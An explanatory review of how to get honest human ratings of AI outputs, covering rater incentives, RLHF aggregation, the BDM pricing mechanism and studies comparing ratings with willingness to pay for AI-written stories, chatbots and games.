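# Getting honest human ratings of AI outputs when raters have reasons to misreport

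## Why a rater may not report what they think

Human ratings of AI outputs are people's judgements of the text, code or images an AI system produces. Developers use them to train models, compare them and decide what to release. The people who give the ratings are called raters here, though many papers call them annotators or labellers. A rating is only useful if it matches what the rater thinks, and raters can have reasons to report something else. Methods for dealing with this problem come from experimental economics, which studies how people behave when their choices have real consequences, and mechanism design, which studies rules that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants.

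### What raters do, and what happens to their answers

The simplest format is a score for a single response, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes comparison as the more common method. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which makes a tie impossible. Raters may also rank several answers at once. Consumer products often ask only for a thumbs up or down. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent.

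Human ratings of AI outputs are used in several ways. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, compare answers from two models, and their votes produce a leaderboard. Companies collect preferences from ordinary users to choose between versions of a product. In safety work, raters judge how harmful a piece of text is.

The best-known use is training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects human comparisons of its answers, and fits a second model, the reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

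$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The formula uses one scale for everybody, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when raters do disagree, a reward model with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. This voting rule ranks each answer by how often a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Raters who compare answers for RLHF are therefore doing something much like voting, whether or not they think of it that way.

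### Honest error and strategic rating

Many bad ratings involve no dishonesty. Raters work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Some have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or made up a view on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people which of two texts they preferred, then secretly swapped their answers. The participants missed 91% of the swaps.

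Strategic rating differs from honest error in that the rater knowingly reports a judgement they don't hold to gain something, which may be money, approval, saved time or a result they want. The line between the two is blurry when raters don't pay attention. A rater may miss a mistake because they are tired, which is an error, or because they chose to skim when careful reading earns nothing extra.

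Confused raters and strategic raters need different remedies. Better instructions or more time can help a confused rater, but they don't remove a motive to misreport. Consistency checks can miss strategic raters. Ghafouri and colleagues look for answers that stay the same over time and across rewordings, and a rater who inflates the score of the same favourite every day would pass. The standard accuracy measure for reward models may not help either. Wu found that it barely changed when experimenters corrupted between a sixth and a third of the labels, which was enough to halve the reward signal.

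### Five reasons to misreport

Raters sometimes misreport because nothing depends on their answer. A shopper asked whether they would pay £20 a month for a chatbot can easily say yes, since they won't be charged. Economists call the gap between such answers and what people do when the answer has consequences "hypothetical bias".

A rater may also want to please whoever is watching. For example, a paid rater who can see which answer came from the client's new model may praise it to please the client. Similarly, participants in a study may change their answers because of what they believe the researcher wants, which is called an experimenter demand effect. Blind rating, in which the rater scores an output without knowing who or what made it, is a partial remedy because it makes it harder to flatter or punish a particular maker. But a rater may still recognise a model from its style or guess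 the study's purpose from the questions, and blind rating doesn't give raters a reason to read more carefully.

Raters may also misreport to save effort. A student with twenty course-evaluation questions may tick "4" for every one. An annotator paid a fixed sum per comparison can raise their hourly earnings by picking the longer answer without reading either. An employer can test its annotators and drop the careless ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with anonymous chatbot users, for whom contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible. It proposes using the gap in performance between models to work out how much weight to give a user's votes.

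Rewarding raters for agreement causes a subtler problem, because it gives them a reason to report what they expect others to say instead of what they think. If a platform flags annotators who depart from the majority, an annotator who spots an error that most people will miss is better off not reporting it. Some payment rules, known as peer prediction, compare raters with one another but try to avoid this problem.

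Finally, the rater may want to change the outcome. Someone who thinks a café deserves four stars may give it one star to pull down its 4.8 average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined. Under the Borda count, for example, an answer gets one point each time a rater ranks it above another, and raters can sometimes change the winner by misreporting. Suppose three raters prefer answer A, then B, then C, and two prefer B, then C, then A. If all five report honestly, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If two of A's supporters still rank A first but falsely rank B last, B falls to 5, C rises to 4, and A wins with 6.

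Raters may also exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters can manipulate standard RLHF by misreporting how strong their preferences are. Suppose that, over many similar comparisons, one rater really favours style X 60% of the time and a second favours it 30% of the time. Their pooled share for X is 45%, so style Y gets the higher score. If the first rater votes for X every time, the share rises to 65% and X gets the higher score. The paper also proves that standard RLHF is strategyproof in an idealised limit where raters always answer a given comparison the same way, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. These results don't establish how many raters try to manipulate the outcome, and one contractor among thousands probably has little to gain by it.

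### When honesty is the best-paying answer

A procedure is incentive-compatible if a rater does best under it by reporting the truth. Take a rater who compares two summaries of an article. After reading both she thinks B is more accurate, and she puts the chance that an expert would agree at 80%. But A is longer and more polished, so she gives it a 70% chance of winning the majority among the other raters. Her expected pay depends on the rule:

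| Payment rule | If she answers B (her real view) | If she answers A |
|---|---|---|
| $1 whatever she answers | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1 if she matches the majority of other raters | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| $1 if she matches an expert's later check | $0.80 | $0.20 |

She earns more by lying under the majority rule and more by being honest under the expert check, which makes the expert check incentive-compatible for her. The flat dollar gives her no reason to lie, but no reason to be careful either. If she would pay 10 cents to avoid reading the summaries, then under the flat dollar she nets $0.90 by reading and $1.00 by guessing. Under the expert check she nets $0.70 on average by reading and $0.50 by tossing a coin. However, somebody has to pay the expert, and for many questions about AI outputs no expert has the right answer.

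This arithmetic assumes that the rater understands and trusts the rule. A rule that is sound in theory can still confuse the people who use it. Economists call a procedure "behaviourally incentive-compatible" only if real people, and not just ideal reasoners, tell the truth under it.

### Why economists pay for answers and psychologists often do not

Experimental economists have worked on this problem for more than half a century and have firm norms, which Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, traces to pioneers such as Vernon Smith and Charles Plott. The central norm is that what participants earn must depend on what they decide. Smith accepted that people will play along with imaginary profits, but thought such motives were weak, erratic and easily outweighed by the effort of deciding. His theory of induced value requires that participants always want more of the reward, that the reward depend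 on their choices, and that it outweigh their other motives. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found this theory in all three of the standard methods texts they reviewed, along with a ban on deception and a preference for neutral instructions.

The ban on deception protects the incentives, because a promise of payment has no effect on participants who doubt it. Gneezy recounts that Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this concern by deceiving some participants and telling them so afterwards. Fewer of those participants returned for a later study, and many who did behaved differently. Neutral instructions have participants trade an unnamed commodity rather than wheat or meat, so that outside feelings don't affect their choices.

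Psychologists more often pay everyone a flat fee or give course credit, partly because many of their questions concern attitudes or perceptions, where no answer is better than another and so there is no performance to reward. They also worry that paying people reduces their interest in the task, an effect psychologists began to document in the early 1970s. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing.

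The evidence only partly supports the economists. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies in 1999 and found that incentives most commonly had no effect on average performance, although pay did help in judgement tasks and often reduced the spread of answers. Neutral wording can also hurt performance. On one logic puzzle, about 20% of participants solved an abstract version with cards and colours, while about 60% solved the same puzzle when it was framed as a question about the drinking age in a bar. Stakes worth more than a month's pay made no significant difference.

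A flat fee looks reasonable for AI ratings when raters find the task interesting and have no stake in the result. It works much less well when careful reading is tedious, and it does not protect against a rater who wants a particular model to win.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, includes the design of rating pipelines in its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls this "a mechanism design problem", but the problems it lists with raters are mostly sources of error: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, comes closer to what economists mean by mechanism design, listing labellers who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. The difference affects which remedies look promising.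 For example, AISI wants to test giving more weight to ratings that raters say they are confident about. That could work well with raters who are trying to help, but a rater who wants to move the outcome would claim to be certain every time.

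## A story labelled as written by AI: ratings against willingness to pay

Readers tend to rate creative writing lower when they believe an AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments that held the text fixed and changed only what readers believed about its author. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the effect persisted when the researchers asked readers to judge coherence and logic instead of art, and when they described the AI as a human writer's tool. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists similar results for paintings, music and news headlines.

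Someone who dislikes the idea of AI fiction can rate a story 3 out of 10 and lose nothing, even if they want to keep reading it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether readers who think less of an AI-labelled story also give up less money and time for it.

### One story with two supposed authors

In December 2024 Abel and Johnson recruited 654 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. They gave everyone a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and told them they would read an unpublished story representative of his writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 had actually written the story when asked for one in Brown's style about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Abel and Johnson then told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author and told the other half nothing more, which left that half with every reason to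 think the story was Brown's.

The story broke off just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then stated their willingness to pay (WTP) for the ending, meaning the most they would give up to read it. They did this once in money, up to 50 cents from a bonus, and once in work, up to six minutes of typing out a text. Afterwards they rated the story from 0 to 10 on seven statements, and Abel and Johnson combined these ratings into a quality index.

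| Measure | Readers who thought Brown wrote it | Difference under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality index | (baseline) | −0.28 SD |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0–10) | 6.88 | −0.79 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0–10) | 4.58 | −0.78 |
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent reading the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |

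The index is in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the usual spread of answers. A drop of 0.28 SD puts the average reader in the AI group below about 61% of the other group, if the ratings follow a bell curve. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in money, work and reading time easily could be. The groups did differ on one measure of attention, which was whether readers remembered who had said a particular line. In the Brown group 86% remembered, and the share in the AI group was about six percentage points lower.

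Abel and Johnson then asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if a human had written the story instead of AI, or AI instead of a human. Most (61.9%) said no, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Among those who said they would pay more for human writing, readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.5 SD lower than those who did not, but offered about the same money and work. In a summary of the study, Abel and Johnson conclude that many consumers seem unwilling to spend in line with their beliefs.

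### How the BDM mechanism works

If Abel and Johnson had charged people whatever they offered, participants would have had a reason to offer too little, as buyers do when they haggle. To avoid this they used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, named after the three researchers who published it in 1964. For money, it works like this:

1. The reader states the most they would pay for the ending.
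2. A computer draws a price at random, ignoring what the reader said.
3. If the reader's bid is at least as high as the price, they get the ending and pay the drawn price, which may be well below their bid.
4. If the bid is lower than the price, they pay nothing and don't get the ending.

Abel and Johnson added a random choice between money and work, so participants didn't know which of their two bids would count.

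Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader, and the price is equally likely to be any whole number of cents from 1 to 50. If she bids 20, she buys whenever the price is 20 or less. At a price of 5 she gains 15 cents' worth, and at 20 she breaks even. Averaged over all 50 prices, including those at which she buys nothing, her gain is 3.8 cents. Other bids do worse:

| Bid | What happens | Average gain |
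|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | She misses the ending at prices from 11 to 19, where buying would have paid off | 2.9 cents |
| 20 cents | She buys only when the ending is worth the price | 3.8 cents |
| 30 cents | She also buys at prices from 21 to 30, losing up to 10 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 40 cents | She also buys at prices from 21 to 40, losing up to 20 cents | −0.4 cents |

The same reasoning proves the general case. Her bid determines whether she buys, but doesn't affect the price. Bidding below her true value can only make her miss purchases she would have gained from, and bidding above it can only add purchases that cost more than the ending is worth to her. An honest bid therefore does at least as well as any other, whatever price the computer draws. If she had to pay her own bid, an honest bid would gain her nothing, while a bid of 10 would save her 10 cents one time in five.

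However, small mistakes are cheap. If the true value is $v$, the bid is $b$, and prices are spread evenly between 0 and $R$, then a wrong bid costs on average

$$\frac{(b-v)^2}{2R}.$$

With prices up to 50 cents, a rater who bids 10 cents above or below their true value loses about one cent on average, and one who is 5 cents off loses a quarter of a cent. The expected loss in Abel and Johnson's study was half that, because the money bid had a 50% chance of counting.

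### Many people bid wrongly

Researchers can test whether people understand the BDM mechanism by using it on an object whose value everyone knows. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 participants in a German laboratory a virtual object to keep or sell. Keeping it earned one group 60 units of experimental money and the other group 30. Participants named the lowest price they would accept, and sold at a randomly drawn price if that price was at least as high. The best answer was the object's value (one unit more did equally well), but only 13.3% of the 60-unit group and 5.3% of the 30-unit group gave it, and most participants asked for too much.

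In earlier experiments that Späth cites, 16.7% of participants answered correctly in Cason and Plott's study and 7.9% in the study by Bull and colleagues. But in Uganda, Burchardi and colleagues found that about 86% of bids were rational. People probably make errors because they treat the task as an ordinary sale, where asking for a higher price can bring in more money. Späth found that participants who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to answer correctly.

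These errors matter less when researchers compare two groups, since a habit of bidding too high affects both. Späth's participants did ask more for the more valuable object, averaging 73 units against 54, but the true gap was 30 units, not 19. If Abel and Johnson's participants made similar mistakes, their bids would understate any real difference between the human and AI labels. The bidding slider may have added to this because it started at the mean value. Participants who didn't understand the task, or didn't care, could leave it near there whichever label they had seen.

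Abel and Johnson gave participants two worked examples, but training may not be enough to fix the problem. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, gave online participants several examples and a series of comprehension questions, corrected their wrong answers, and removed people who weren't paying attention. The remaining 2,575 participants then named selling prices for cards worth $1 or $3. Only 15.5% of their offers matched the card's value, and 30.9% came within 10% of it.

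Drichoutis and colleagues also varied the chance that a participant's decisions would lead to real payment, from certainty down to 0.2%, and told one group that the money was hypothetical. Neither change made a detectable difference, so the low cost of mistakes can't be the main reason people make them. Participants did better in a second-price auction, where they competed in groups of four and the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. In that auction, 42.9% of offers were within 10% of the card's value.

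Another option is a price list. The participant says yes or no to buying at 5 cents, at 10 cents and so on, and the researcher carries out the answer in one randomly chosen row. Each question is easier than naming a maximum price, but showing all the rows together could distort answers, according to work by Brown and Healy that Drichoutis and colleagues cite. Showing the rows separately in random order seemed to help. Drichoutis and colleagues also cite evidence that people misbid about as often in several formats simpler than BDM. Späth suggests checking comprehension with an object of known value, which would at least show the researcher who has misunderstood before the real bidding starts.

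### The difference the experiment could have missed

The label may have had some effect on what people would pay, even though the result was near zero. Abel and Johnson can rule out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than 0.18 SD, which is about 3 cents or 18 seconds of typing. They would probably have detected a drop in money offers of more than about a sixth.

But Abel and Johnson's own data suggest that a smaller drop was more likely in the first place. Across all participants, someone whose quality rating was one SD higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 SD. If offers fell with ratings at the same rate, the label would reduce offers by 0.28 × 4.8, or about 1.3 cents. The experiment can't distinguish that from zero, and would have needed about 4,800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The link between ratings and offers might not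 hold when a label causes the change in ratings, but the data fit two explanations. Either readers say they think less of AI writing and then ignore this when they pay, or they pay slightly less, as their ratings imply.

The same problem affects the finding about people who say they prefer human writing. Their 0.5 SD drop in ratings predicts a fall of 2.4 cents in willingness to pay, and there were only about 240 of them.

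Evidence from music suggests that an AI label does affect willingness to pay. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music, varying whether a song was made by a human or AI and whether listeners knew. Listeners who didn't know slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as human ones. Telling listeners that a song was made by AI lowered both their appreciation and their willingness to pay. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), the same researchers attribute this mainly to pop listeners.

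Even the effect on ratings can be hard to detect in a small study. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read very short stories by an AI and found no reliable difference in ratings between stories labelled as human-written and those labelled as AI-written. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, about 4% lower. That is not far from the 6.2% in the much larger set of experiments by Raj and colleagues.

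### What a bid for the ending measures

Abel and Johnson's participants may have wanted the ending because they were curious about the professor, just as people often finish a detective story they think is badly written to find out who did it. The paper says the story was interrupted at the midpoint, while the *Pre-analysis Plan* puts the interruption about two thirds of the way through. Participants offered, on average, more than two minutes of typing for the ending, which those who got it read in about 55 seconds. That looks more like curiosity (or confusion about the task) than a careful judgement of the prose.

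The AI label may have made readers more curious about the ending. Those who saw it were more likely to expect that the professor would use AI himself, and some may have wondered how an AI would end a story about AI. That curiosity could offset a lower opinion of the writing. But fewer than 1% of participants said they would pay more for an AI story because they were curious about AI. Bids also rose with quality ratings, so they didn't reflect curiosity alone.

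Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to the decision to start a story. They point out that readers in both groups spent similar time on the first part, but these readers were already in a paid study and had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. To check whether the AI group felt let down by the ending, Abel and Johnson counted how many words people typed afterwards. The AI group typed about 22 words, compared with 19 in the other group, but after extreme values were capped, the difference fell to under 2 words and could easily be chance.

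The bids are decent evidence that an AI label doesn't make many readers abandon a story they are already well into. They are much weaker evidence of whether someone would buy an AI-written novel, because readers had at most 50 cents at stake, from a bonus the researchers had just given them, and decided in private. Abel and Johnson note that some people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

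### A lower rating can be sincere

The ratings may have been honest despite the gap between them and the bids. They dropped most on whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal, and a reader can sincerely believe that both depend on who wrote the story. Raj and colleagues likewise found that perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings.

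Labels also change how much work readers think went into a text. Todasco and Cesare's participants guessed that a story took about 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human-written, and 6 minutes when the same story was labelled as AI-written. Those who thought it took longer also tended to enjoy it more. The lower ratings could also come from an experimenter demand effect, which needs to be tested separately.

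A sincere rating can still be inaccurate. An AI label doesn't change how coherent a text is, yet Raj and colleagues found that readers gave labelled texts lower ratings even for coherence. Paying raters wouldn't necessarily fix this, since they may believe what they report. A developer who wants to know how good the text itself is would do better to use blind rating. A publisher that must label its AI-written books also needs to know how customers will react to the label.

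### The misled control group

Abel and Johnson acknowledge that they misled the control group, and they told participants the truth at the end. Brown had agreed to the use of his name. Abel and Johnson's trial registration, *AI vs human writing* (2025), describes relabelling as a common technique in this research, and other studies have used it too. Todasco and Cesare credited AI stories to an invented "J. Taylor". *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* describes an earlier study in which researchers presented human-written emails as partly the work of AI. With relabelling, both groups see exactly the same text, so differences in quality can't explain the result, but the method breaks experimental economists' rule against deception.

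Some readers in the control group may have suspected that AI wrote the story, especially because it was about AI and writing. That would have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of the label's effect. They can't all have suspected it, or the ratings wouldn't have differed so clearly.

A bigger problem is that the control group thought they were reading an acclaimed author. Part of the 0.28 SD gap may therefore reflect Brown's reputation, and a story credited to an unknown human might also have scored lower than one credited to Brown. Todasco and Cesare included a group who saw no author's name, and their average rating was 4.37, slightly below the AI label's 4.52. The difference was within chance, but it gives no sign that an AI label is worse than no label. Brown's reputation makes the payment result more surprising, since even an admired name didn't detectably raise what people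 would pay.

Researchers can avoid deception by using real human and AI works with true labels, as Friedrichsen and colleagues did with songs, but the works then differ in more than their labels. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for an experiment with art prints and mugs, deals with this by screening the works first. For the prints, participants estimate the chance that a human made each image, and the researchers keep only images whose average estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. They then match human and AI images that people would pay similar amounts for without knowing the source. Buyers see true labels and bid from a £12 budget in second-price auctions for whole items. Before bidding, they get an explanation of why honest bidding is best and a practice round with feedback. This design removes the deception and the half-read story and should reduce misbidding, but it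 takes a lot more work. The first round of screening for the images alone requires more than 1,000 people.

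## Chatbots and computer games priced by their users

Abel and Johnson sold their readers a real ending, which meant drawing prices, paying bonuses and explaining an unfamiliar kind of auction. Most people who collect ratings of AI outputs won't go to that trouble, and often they may not need to. Three experiments from 2026 asked people to rate and price AI products. Only one carried out the purchases, so comparing the three gives some idea of how useful people's answers are when no purchase follows.

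### Bids for subscriptions that nobody could buy

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots. All 530 had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, a study in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers. Kirk and colleagues used those old ratings to train two of the chatbots. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned each rater's tastes. The third was an ordinary Llama model from Meta, and the fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user added to its instructions.

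Participants talked to all four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, in four rounds on different subjects. After each round they ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a week's subscription to each.

The chatbots ranked in the same order by ratings and by bids. Compared with the ordinary Llama model, the personalised chatbot's ratings were 5.8 points higher and its bids 43 cents higher. The chatbot trained on pooled ratings was 4.3 points and 33 cents higher, while the one with the user description was 3.6 points and 22 cents lower. Participants' ratings and bids agreed on the best chatbot in 72.3% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if both picks from the four were random.

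No money changed hands in the bidding that appears to support the ratings. The instructions said that the researchers would select one chatbot at random, and that anyone whose bid covered its cost would get access at that cost. This is the BDM mechanism with an undisclosed cost in place of a random price, so bidding honestly is still the best strategy. Kirk and colleagues later told participants that they couldn't provide any subscriptions, for technical and ethical reasons, and their paper calls the bids hypothetical.

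It is harder to tell whether participants considered their bids hypothetical. They had the same reason to bid honestly as in a real sale only if they believed that the university would sell them a week of "Model C". The offer broke experimental economists' rule against deception whether or not participants believed it.

The bids also look a lot like the ratings converted to money. Each extra rating point went with a bid about 7 cents higher for the two trained chatbots, and each lost point with a bid about 6 cents lower for the one that did worse. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's top-rated choice matched the top choice in the rankings they had just given 68.8% of the time, so the bids agreed with the ratings about as well as the rankings did. A participant who has just set four sliders for quality may repeat the pattern on four sliders for price.

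Participants' actions matched their stated views much less often, in only about 30 to 39% of cases. Kirk and colleagues recorded which chatbot people wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each one. Although nobody was thinking of this behaviour as an answer, it may have reflected more than preference. The instructions asked participants to talk to every chatbot long enough to form an opinion, and people may well write more to a chatbot that has misunderstood them. Nothing depended on this behaviour either, so the low agreement is weak evidence against the ratings.

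### One bid per person

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 Americans to rate answers from Gemini, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT, with the names hidden. The models explained an economic concept, drafted an email to a manager and helped someone choose between two holidays. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 7 on qualities such as clarity, prose and originality. They then picked one model and bid for premium access to it from a $15 bonus. Karim described the BDM mechanism to them but never carried out the payments, and acknowledges that the bids were hypothetical or at best weakly incentivised.

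The average bid was $6.70. People who rated their chosen model one point higher for style bid 52 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are too limited to support Karim's conclusion that users expect good writing and don't pay extra for it. The 95% margin of error runs from about 76 cents less per point to $1.79 more, and $1.79 is over a quarter of the average bid. Scores for style and usefulness were also correlated (0.74), which makes it hard to isolate the value of style with so few people.

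Karim did find a link among the 20 or so people who chose ChatGPT, who bid $3.77 more for each point of style. Karim interprets this as a brand premium, but these participants never saw the brand. With four models tested separately, there is about a 9% chance that at least one would show a link that strong by luck, and Karim also looked at other subgroups.

A bigger problem with Karim's design is that each person bid only once, on their favourite. A wealthy enthusiast might bid $12 and a thrifty student $3 for text they like equally well, and such differences can easily hide any effect of quality. Making the bids real wouldn't have fixed this. In PRISM-X, everyone priced all four chatbots, so these differences between people mostly cancelled out.

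### Games that people paid to play

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a real market in small computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. In the first study, 296 people designed games by messaging an AI coding agent, which rewrote a plain black-and-white game resembling Tetris or Pong over three rounds of messages. For other games, an AI wrote a single message to the same agent with no human help.

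The participants then became buyers. They tried out a game and stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The BDM mechanism set the price, between $0 and $1, and buyers paid it out of their bonuses.

Buyers offered 47 cents on average for games the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and sold their games to 549 new buyers. These buyers also offered more on average for the AI's games than for the professionals' games.

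Some buyers saw labels before bidding that showed whether a human or an AI had designed each game, but this made no detectable difference to the AI's lead. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't see the labels and 6.0 cents among those who did. Buyers without labels couldn't tell who had designed the games, putting the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Buyers with labels recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games, so they hadn't ignored them.

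The result resembles Abel and Johnson's and has a similar weakness. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so disclosure could have erased most of the AI's lead without the study detecting it. An AI also wrote all the code for the "human" games, so the study didn't compare handmade games with machine-made ones.

The 549 later buyers also rated each game from 1 to 9 for fun, creativity, polish and clarity. These ratings predicted what they would pay. When a buyer rated one game a standard deviation higher than another on the four scales combined, they offered about 15 cents more for it, a large difference given that the average offer for a human-designed game was under 40 cents. The fun rating alone predicted offers nearly as well. The AI's games also got higher ratings than both the amateurs' and the professionals', so a researcher who had only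 collected ratings would have picked the same winner.

But everyone who rated the games also bid on them. Having money at stake may have made people more attentive, which could have improved their ratings. The study can't show how well ratings predict payment when the raters never expect to pay.

### How far stated prices overshoot

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies of other products and found that people overstated what they would really pay by 21% on average. The gap was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods, which buyers put a lot of effort into choosing. One likely reason for the overstatement is that people can answer a survey without considering whether they can afford the product.

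Estimates of the overstatement are often higher for public goods, such as environmental protection. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, cites reviews with estimates from 35% to 200%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 valuation studies, puts stated values at about twice the real ones.

A chatbot subscription is a private purchase, so 21% is probably the better starting point. The average bid in PRISM-X was $2.96 a week. If those bids were inflated by 21%, the real figure would be about $2.45. Adjusting stated prices for the usual error in this way is the simplest form of statistical calibration. However, the 21% is an average over very different products, and it would be the wrong correction for any participant who thought the sale was real. Researchers can calibrate more reliably by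 collecting both stated and real bids from a small group, then using the relationship between them to adjust the bids of a larger group that gives only stated bids. This method requires some real sales, and the relationship may not hold for a different product.

### Two overvalued models, correctly ranked

A developer choosing between two models may not care that people overstate both prices. Fitzgerald separates experiments that measure a level, such as the average price people would pay for a chatbot, from experiments that measure an effect, such as how much more they would pay for model B than for model A. The bias in a level is the stated price minus the real price. The bias in an effect is a difference of differences:

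$$\text{bias in B's lead} = (B_{\text{stated}} - A_{\text{stated}}) - (B_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{real}}).$$

Suppose people would really pay $4 a week for A and $5 for B, so that B's real lead is $1. A survey could go wrong in several ways:

| What people do when they won't have to pay | Stated price of A | Stated price of B | B's stated lead | Bias in B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $2 to both | $6.00 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
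| Add 50% to both | $6.00 | $7.50 | $1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Add $2 to A and 50 cents to B | $6.00 | $5.50 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Add 50 cents to A and take 50 cents off B | $4.50 | $4.50 | $0 | −$1.00 |

When people add $2 to their values for both models, the survey results are too high but the ranking and the size of B's lead are correct. The developer can safely choose B, but would lose customers by charging $7. When people add 50% to both values, the ranking is still correct but the lead is too big. If B costs an extra $1.20 a week to run, the survey would make it look worth the money when it isn't.

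The ranking itself fails when people exaggerate more for A than for B, which might happen if A has a warm manner that people like to praise but wouldn't pay for. In the last row, the errors cancel out, so a study that checked only whether people overstate on average would find no bias, even though B's lead has disappeared.

Fitzgerald is mainly worried about this last kind of mistake. Several recent studies have found no significant average difference between real and hypothetical answers, and other researchers cite them as a reason not to pay participants. The problem is easier to see as a regression. Let $D$ be 1 for bids on model B and 0 for bids on A, and let $S$ be 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. A bid is then

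$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is B's real lead and $\beta_3$ is the bias that hypothetical stakes add to that lead. The average effect of hypothetical stakes is $\beta_2$ plus $\beta_3$ times the share of bids that are for B. In the last row of the table, $\beta_2$ is 50 cents and $\beta_3$ is minus one dollar, so the average effect is zero when each model gets the same number of bids. Researchers can find $\beta_3$ only by varying both the model and the stakes in the same experiment.

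Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper of the same title re-analyses three experiments that varied both the stakes and a second factor. In one, people divided €5 with a stranger, and hypothetical stakes made them 9.3 percentage points more generous. Hypothetical stakes also lowered the measured effect of describing the choice as giving rather than taking, by 9.5 points. In another, hypothetical stakes made shoppers 18 points more likely to say they would buy a yogurt, but biased the measured effect of a virtual-reality shop by only about 5 points.

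None of the three biases in effects was clearly different from zero, so the logic of Fitzgerald's argument is stronger than the evidence for it. These biases are also hard to detect. Fitzgerald cites an estimate that detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes eight times as many participants as detecting the main effect.

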